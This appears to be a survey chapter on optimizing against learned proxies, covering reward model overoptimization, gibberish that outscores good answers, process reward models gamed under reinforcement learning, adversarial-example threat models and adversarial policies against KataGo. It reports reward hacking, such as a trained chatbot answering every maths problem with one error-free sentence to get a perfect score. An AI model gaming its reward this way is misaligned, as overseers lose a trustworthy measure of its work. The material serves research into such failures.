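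Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue for ranking. They train the surrogate to put better designs above worse ones, mostly using pairs with one design from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest. Squared error gives only a weak guarantee about order. If the good and bad designs differ by at least γ in true value, a surrogate can rank a pair wrongly only if at least one of its two scores is off by γ/2 or more, so

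$$\Pr(\text{wrong order})\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,\big(\text{squared error on good designs}+\text{squared error on bad designs}\big)$$

With γ = 0.1 and both squared errors at 0.001, this bound allows up to 80% of pairs to be in the wrong order. Lyu and colleagues derive a tighter bound for ranking under certain conditions, but a tighter upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

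Their method scored 0.959 on the four-legged robot and 0.941 on the ant-like robot, where Trabucco and colleagues' plain gradient ascent had scored 0.293. The two methods scored about the same on the superconductor and DNA binding tasks, so the better training goal helped most where plain gradient ascent had failed.

Ranking error is still an average, however. Given 1,000 designs with true values from 0 to 1, a surrogate could score every design exactly right except the worst, which it scores 2. It would rank 99.8% of all pairs correctly, and 99.9% of the pairs that contain exactly one of the ten best designs, but maximizing it would return the worst design. A surrogate that scores every design 0.5 too high has a squared error more than 60 times as large, but maximizing it returns the best design.

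No choice of training goal makes up for missing data. Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on ranking error that grows as the best designs get farther from the measured ones, and the error also grew with distance in their experiments. They say that beyond some point no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions, but the bound can't establish this, since the true error might stay small. Qian and colleagues review proofs that some problems are impossible, but these cover only particular families of functions, and nobody has shown that the functions in protein or robot design belong to them.

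## Reward models under optimization

A reward model does for chatbot answers what a surrogate does for proteins and wings, but engineers fit it to comparisons instead of measured values. For each prompt x, the data contain an answer y₊ that a judge preferred and an answer y₋ that the judge rejected. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\,\sigma\big(V(x,y_+)-V(x,y_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

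The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts that a judge would prefer it 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. As Zhao explains, adding the same number to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the model may learn about format and polite refusals but not about subtle factual errors.

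The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open-weight model, reaches 69.97% on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences. Picking the best of four answers is harder, and the strongest model on that benchmark does so only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also tests models on choices among more than two answers, and marks each choice as correct or incorrect.

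### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy counts the pairs that a reward model gets wrong but ignores the size of each error. The surrogate in the last section that scored one terrible design far too high still ranked 99.8% of pairs correctly. Conversely, suppose a reward model scores the best of 1,000 answers far above the others and ranks the remaining 999 in reverse order. It ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but maximizing it returns the best answer.

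*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still take arbitrarily longer to train a chatbot than one that ranks almost every pair wrong. Reinforcement learning makes a chatbot more likely to write the answers that score higher than its others, so training makes little progress if all its usual answers score nearly the same, even when they are ranked correctly. The proof assumes a simplified chatbot with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

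Accuracy also depends on which answers are in the test pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that, during training, a reward model scores only what the chatbot currently writes, which may differ a lot from the answers in a benchmark. To measure how much this matters, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true objective and the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, they compared the gain in the true objective from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the true objective directly.

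Pairwise accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs had a preferred answer near the top of the quality range and a rejected one in the middle, probably because strong optimization produces mostly high-ranked answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weaker correlations for reward models that must match individual users' tastes. Across three benchmarks, the rank correlation between a model's benchmark position and its position after optimization was 0.03 to 0.37.

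### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for the answers that a leading reward model scores highest, whether or not they are language. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they say ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the target's score, and scrambled its output with one of two fixed rules before scoring, so that the search covered gibberish instead of fluent text. The training used only the target's scores, which chatbot training ordinarily uses too.

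They then scored eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts and compared each output with the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment on the related Qwen model that scored 69.97% on *RMGAP*.

| Text scored | Llama-based model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
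| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish found by search, first rule | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish found by search, second rule | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning text was a mix of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, and GPT-5's story scored +30.63. If the scores are on the scale of the training loss, the average lead of 26.3 points under the second rule corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

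The random tokens are a control for the possibility that the reward model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data. None of the 800 random sequences beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model. Scrambled text from before the reinforcement learning also scored badly, with an average of −18.15 and only 1.1% of outputs above the reference. Unfamiliar inputs generally score badly, but the search found exceptions that score extremely well. An engineer who tested the reward model on random unfamiliar text would therefore wrongly conclude that it handles such text correctly. Testing image classifiers on random noise was just as misleading.

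Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the winning sequences. Under the first rule, the first 1,792 tokens scored about +7, and the full 2,048 scored above +30. The high score depended on the whole sequence, so testing short fragments would not have revealed the problem either.

The experiment shows that such inputs exist and that reinforcement learning can find them, but ordinary training might not. Zhang and colleagues used scrambling to move the search out of natural language, and they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. A chatbot starts from fluent text, and engineers would notice if it began to write gibberish, but they are more likely to miss errors in answers that still read well.

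### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. It should be harder to fool, because every step has to pass. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested whether it is, using mathematical reasoning and models from two families. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the solution's score is the score after its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so the solution's score is its lowest step score.

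The first tests involved no optimization. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics changed the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a false assumption to a step lowered it by 0.78 for the Qwen model but by only 0.15 for the Skywork model. For solutions paired with the wrong question, Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model detects the mismatch and the Qwen model does not, but in their table of averages the Qwen model's score falls more.

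They then searched for short strings of tokens that raise the score of any flawed solution they are added to. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best string of 100 tokens raised the smallest Skywork model's score from 0.305 to 0.924. For the Skywork model with 7 billion parameters, the score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and for the Qwen model it fell from 0.287 to 0.245. On this evidence, an engineer would have judged the Qwen model the safest to optimize against.

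Reinforcement learning gave the opposite impression. Tiwari and colleagues trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, using only the process reward as the target. When the small Skywork model supplied the reward, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The chatbot had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so a score based on the worst step is perfect. A failed search with one method is therefore weak evidence about what a different optimizer will find.

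The Skywork failure was subtler. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained chatbot's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward, which training had raised from 0.246 to 0.641, fell to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived the rewording, but it can hardly reflect much better mathematics, since almost none of the chatbot's answers were right during training. Rewording had barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions in the first tests, so the reward model's sensitivity to style became apparent only after optimization had exploited it.

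These results come from a small chatbot that could almost never solve the problems it was given, so it had few honest ways to raise its reward. A stronger chatbot might have gained more reward by solving problems. The Qwen model's makers trained it to find mistakes and not to reward progress, so its failure isn't entirely an error in the learned model.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Most optimization against a reward model stops long before the answers become nonsense, so engineers need to know how far they can optimize before the answers start to get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, and most later studies start from their work. Tracing how answer quality changes throughout optimization would take an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a fixed reward model, called the gold reward, in place of the true objective. The gold model had 6 billion parameters,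 and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion.

1. A chatbot writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair, which gives 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% serve as a test set.
3. A proxy reward model learns from the other 90,000.
4. An optimizer raises the proxy's score, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.
5. The gold model scores the optimized answers.

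Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimizer had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original chatbot. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. They set the gold score of the original chatbot to zero and found that the average gold score R followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

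The constants α and β are different for each method and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain grows with d and the damage with d², which is the KL divergence itself. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
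| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best n here is about 150, and a chatbot that keeps the best of 60,000 answers does worse than one that keeps the best of 10. In reinforcement learning, the score peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more gradually than with best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

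Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results accurately, which makes it more convincing than one fitted afterwards. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smaller values of β. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues as finding the opposite, that overoptimization gets worse with larger reward models and more data. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Wen and colleagues' results are less encouraging, but they measured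 accuracy instead of loss and varied the share of wrong labels.

A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only two sizes. It also describes later work on methods that train directly on preferences, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

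KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimizers. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues explain that a chatbot can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL divergence during training only had the effect of stopping earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence.

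Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh answers as the chatbot changes, but they did not test the estimate. If the constants stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, retraining adds β d log k to the final gold score, so going from 1 round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

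Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true values follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. Engineers have M comparisons and may move the chatbot by at most K nats from its original behaviour. The average gain in true value is then at most

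$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. An optimizer that moves only K nats from a starting point chosen without information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its own information is. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the engineers have learned nothing about the rest. Only about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of m draws from a Gaussian is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts for which no compared answer is relevant.

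It follows that the useful amount of optimization grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, again chosen for illustration:

| Comparisons, M | Largest useful divergence, in nats | Best-of-n with that divergence | Upper limit on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | n ≈ 165 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | n ≈ 1,600 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | n ≈ 16,000 | 4.2 |
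| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | n ≈ 163,000 | 4.7 |

Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, because 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. That figure may be too high. Aouad and colleagues prove that engineers can come close to the limit by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers and picking the highest-ranked relevant one, but this procedure supports only about 1.15 more nats for each tenfold increase. When M and K are large, the gains under the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2, so the general shape is secure but the exact budget is uncertain.

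The theorem limits how high the true value can peak but doesn't explain why it falls afterward. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the comparisons, so its average score for the chosen answers equals their average true value. Optimizing such a proxy harder eventually stops helping but does no harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between a trained network and this ideal estimate.

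Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. For the smallest proxy size, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The √(log M) curve fit the larger proxies almost as well, and it still explained about 95% of the variation when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

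A curve based on log M without the square root did nearly as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxies, and the data can't separate the two at that size. With larger proxies and clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. With either curve, returns to more comparisons shrink quickly. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs each, so it doesn't show the effect of collecting more pairs per prompt. It also used the gold score to locate each peak, which engineers working with real people don't have.

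### What a synthetic gold reward can show

A gold reward can score far more answers than people could label. Aouad and colleagues used one to score a test set of more than a million answers by the same standard. Their experiments and those of Gao and colleagues are good evidence that when a network is trained on comparisons from some source, its scores diverge from that source's under optimization, and that the divergence varies smoothly with the network's size and training data.

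Gao and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about human judgments, because their gold model is itself a learned proxy. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", the correct solution, which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. By gold score, the pothole sentence was the better answer, but most people would disagree.

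Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. As in the design benchmarks with learned scores, errors that the proxy and gold models share would not show up, so the measured damage would be too small. For example, a gold model might also give high scores to some of the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, though nobody has reported testing this.

The comparison also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball, because the judges couldn't tell the difference. A gold model has no intentions that its labels could misrepresent, so this failure can't occur in the synthetic experiments. Adding random label noise, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce it either, because people's errors can be systematic, as when judges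 mistake length for quality.

The gibberish and the failed mathematics are evident without a gold reward, since anyone can recognize nonsense and check an answer to a competition problem. They show that the proxy can fail completely, but not how quickly people's opinion of ordinary answers would fall as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues consider their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the trends in their curves may break down for more capable models that can.

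## Small perturbations versus unrestricted search

Zhang and colleagues let their optimizer search through gibberish, but most studies of image classifiers allow only slight changes to a photograph. A proxy can withstand one kind of search and fail completely under another, so a robustness result means little without a description of the adversary. Four descriptions cover most of the research:

- A norm-bounded adversary starts from a natural input x and may use any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The permitted set is called a norm ball.
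- An unrestricted adversary may submit any input whose true label or value is clear to a person.
- A KL-bounded adversary picks a whole distribution of outputs Q, subject to KL(Q‖D) ≤ K, where D is a reference such as the original chatbot's answers.
- An acting adversary is a policy in some environment, such as a game, and may use any input that its own actions can bring about.

| Adversary | What it may search | What stays fixed | What researchers can prove | What it leaves out |
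|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | Points within ε of a natural input | The natural input and, by assumption, its true label | That no permitted change alters the model's answer | Everything farther away, and small changes that alter the true label |
| Unrestricted | Any input with a clear label | The standard for a clear label | That a particular input is a mistake | Inputs that people disagree about, and how easily an optimizer would find a mistake |
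| KL-bounded | Any distribution within K nats of the reference | The reference distribution | How common a rare kind of output can become | How bad the rare outputs are, and whether an optimizer can find them |
| Acting | Inputs that a policy can reach | The rules of the environment and the model under attack | That the model loses at least as often as it lost to a trained attacker | Flaws that the attacker's training missed |

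### Why the norm ball became standard

Restricting the search to a norm ball around a labelled photograph lets researchers judge attacks automatically. They assume that every image in the ball has the same label as the photograph, so any other prediction from the model counts as a mistake. They can therefore run millions of attacks, rank defences on a common scale and use the same search in adversarial training.

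The norm ball also makes proofs possible. An L-infinity limit of ε caps how far an attacker can move a linear classifier's weighted sum, so the classifier is right on every permitted version of x if

$$y\,(w\cdot x)\;>\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Such a guarantee is called a certificate, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deep networks need looser calculations because computing their exact robustness is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

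Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used these rules. They also found that the measurements were less reliable than they looked. Without a certificate, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and three follow-up studies had shown that 18 defences in total were weaker than first reported. Some papers reported higher accuracy against a stronger attacker, which is impossible if the attacks work properly, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes the same cycle of defences and new attacks, and notes that an attacker needs only one route that the defence doesn't cover.

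### Robust to one kind of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' toy task, in which one reliable number matches the label 95% of the time and thousands of weak numbers each lean slightly towards it. Their second attacker has an L1 limit, which applies to the sum of all the changes, so it can spend its whole allowance on a single number. With the earlier figures of 3,072 weak numbers and a lean of 0.05, the two obvious classifiers do as follows:

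| Classifier uses | Ordinary inputs | Every number may change by 0.1 | Changes may add up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reliable number | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The total of the weak numbers | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. The L1 attacker can reverse the reliable number of an input labelled +1, and the L-infinity attacker can shift the weak numbers of an input labelled −1 so that they lean toward +1. The two results have identical distributions but opposite labels, so a classifier loses on one whatever accuracy it gains on the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

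The conflict is milder in real images. Networks trained against several kinds of change usually made 5–10% more errors on each than networks trained against that kind alone. The exception was handwritten digits, where a network trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks was only about 50% accurate. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a network still makes mistakes but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Attacks that didn't use gradients found these mistakes.

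Later methods have reduced this problem without removing it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may choose any of the three norms, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a network already trained against L-infinity attacks, trained it briefly on 21 kinds of attack, one after another, and measured how its accuracy against each kind changed. The attacks included fog, blur and JPEG artefacts. Training on the norm-bounded attacks tended to improve accuracy against the others, but training on most of the others reduced accuracy against norm-bounded attacks, and overall the losses outweighed the gains.

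### When the true label changes inside the ball

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, which helps only if the true answer also stays the same. Suppose the correct label of a number x is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, and a classifier provably gives the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of the input 0.2. Moving the input to −0.1 changes the correct label, so if the classifier was right at 0.2, it is now wrong.

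In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues built such inputs for real classifiers. They made small changes to images that led people to see a different class, while the best adversarially trained and certified models kept their original predictions, some of them provably. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models less accurate on these inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues came across the same problem when they examined the images that fooled their best network.

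The two failures have different effects when the proxy is the objective. An ordinary adversarial example raises V without raising U, so the optimizer moves towards it. A change that lowers U and leaves V the same is neither rewarded nor penalized, so this kind of damage builds up only if something else pushes in that direction, such as a second objective that rewards shorter answers.

### Rules that real attackers would ignore

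Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that the standard rules don't describe anyone who attacks real systems. They sort attackers by how much freedom they have:

- Some attackers may make only changes that nobody can detect.
- A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop or re-film it, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- Someone in disguise at a guarded entrance can look like anybody, as long as the guards see a normal face.
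- Spammers and malware authors can write anything that still delivers the advertisement or runs the malicious code.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

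They also argue that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest distance possible under any of the norms, but a person would see the same stripes. Two other images can be the same distance from an original, yet one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged, so no choice of ε separates visible changes from invisible ones.

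They also distinguish cases by who moves first, which is less well known but matters more for learned objectives. If attackers commit to a method before the defender trains a model, their inputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and learn to handle them. If the defender goes first, the attackers can look for inputs that fool that particular model. A reward model is normally in this weaker position, because engineers fix its weights and then train a chatbot against it.

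Gilmer and colleagues direct this objection at papers that claim to improve security, and they accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. Errors close to natural inputs are still errors of the proxy, but their absence is only weak evidence that the proxy is accurate on inputs farther away.

### A contest without a norm ball

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for the unrestricted case. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. Attackers would see its code and weights and could submit any picture. A single picture would break the defence if a panel of people unanimously agreed that it showed a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The model could abstain on any image, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first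 defence to last 90 days would win half the prize money.

The task looks feasible because a model can abstain on anything strange and needs to recognize only ordinary birds and bicycles. But without a norm ball, people have to judge every attack, so the contest proposal limited each team to ten a day. There is also no certificate that covers all possible pictures of birds, so a defence that lasted 90 days would have shown only that the people who tried to break it had failed.

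The organizers planned to open the contest only after researchers had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round, and they had not yet set the size of the prize. The 2018 paper therefore describes the contest's rules but reports no results. The best evidence about unrestricted search comes from a field where judging is free.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. An attacker may make any legal move, and the rules determine the winner, so researchers don't need judges.

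The usual target is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network, trained on games KataGo played against itself, suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from any position. KataGo then searches possible continuations to improve on these suggestions, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. The network's estimate is a learned proxy for the actual result, and it is accurate enough in ordinary games for KataGo to beat the best human players.

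Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program to beat it. This attacker began with random weights and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could not see the weights. It faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo as it improved. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With this strategy, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

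Wang and colleagues then prohibited early passing, and the attacker lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a different flaw. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't change its estimate until one move before it loses the ring.

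The attacker loses at Go to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. An expert player on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. So although KataGo plays well on average, it makes an error that people can easily avoid.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the vulnerability. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, already far beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The research website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

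### Defences that new attackers beat

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The second defence repeated the first over nine rounds, each with a new attacker and a retrained KataGo. The third used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, because the network's usual layers process the board in small patches and might have trouble with a ring that spans much of it.

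| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
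| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. All the other successful attacks in the table use variants of the ring. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one variant didn't protect it from the next.

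The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the separate attacker still needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its target.

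*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat this network in 23.91% of games and beat a network with only convolutional layers in 70.44%. The mixed network is better at reading rings, but the paper didn't train a new attacker against it. The original attacker also did badly against KataGo's retrained networks before researchers retrained it, so the result doesn't show that the mixed network would resist a retrained attacker.

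The gap between average and worst-case play also appears outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that two programs for a strategy card game were closely matched against each other but differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them, though this comparison rests on one training run per program. In small games, researchers can check programs against perfect play using exact solvers, which don't exist for full-sized Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses such solvers for Connect Four and Chomp, and distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position).

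Without a norm ball, Tseng and colleagues needed other definitions of robustness. They ask whether an attacker can make the program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and whether the program can overcome a weakness by searching longer. The amount of computation is probably the most useful of these measures for a learned objective, because every proxy has errors somewhere and it matters how much optimization it takes to reach them.

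### Which adversary resembles training on a reward model

A chatbot trained on a reward model starts each answer from nothing. There is a prompt, but no natural answer that its output has to stay close to, so the norm ball has no centre. The earlier example of a proxy that scores answers by their length shows how much the choice of adversary matters. Half of the ordinary answers have 100 words and half have 200, the ideal is 300, and the average true quality is −0.25. If each adversary maximizes the score within its own limits, the results are:

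| Adversary | Longest answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded, may add up to 10 words to an ordinary answer | 210 | −0.22 |
| KL-bounded, with any finite budget of at least 0.7 nats | 200 | −0.1 |
| Acting, a chatbot that can write up to 1,000 words | 1,000 | −4.9 |
| Unrestricted | No limit | No lower limit |

This proxy would pass both the norm-bounded test and the KL-bounded test, and optimizing it within those bounds would even improve the answers. But if the chatbot can write 1,000 words, optimizing the proxy ruins the answers.

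The KL-bounded adversary looks safe here only because ordinary answers never have 1,000 words. A real chatbot would write such an answer now and then. Suppose that it does so once in a million answers, and that a KL-bounded adversary wants to make them as common as possible. Raising their share from p to q costs at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats. The table compares the highest share that a given budget allows with the share that best-of-n produces at the same divergence, if the long answers get the highest scores:

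| KL budget, in nats | Highest possible share of long answers | Best-of-n with that divergence | Share of long answers under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | n ≈ 6 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 41% | n ≈ 400 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 76% | n ≈ 60,000 | 6% |

A KL budget therefore fits one part of chatbot training well, since engineers commonly penalize departures from the original chatbot. But it also allows a perfectly informed optimizer, which would use the entire budget on the flaw. Best-of-n uses most of its budget on other high-scoring answers, and reinforcement learning probably falls in between, depending on how easily it finds the flaw. Gao and colleagues' finding that different optimizers reach different quality at the same divergence is consistent with this.

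The unrestricted adversary can search as freely as an optimizer, but it looks for a different kind of error. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a single mistake is enough to defeat a model. Many of a reward model's mistakes do no harm, because an optimizer exploits only large overestimates. The contest also excludes pictures on which people disagree, but nothing stops a chatbot from giving answers whose quality is hard to judge, and the reward model's errors on those answers are the hardest to notice.

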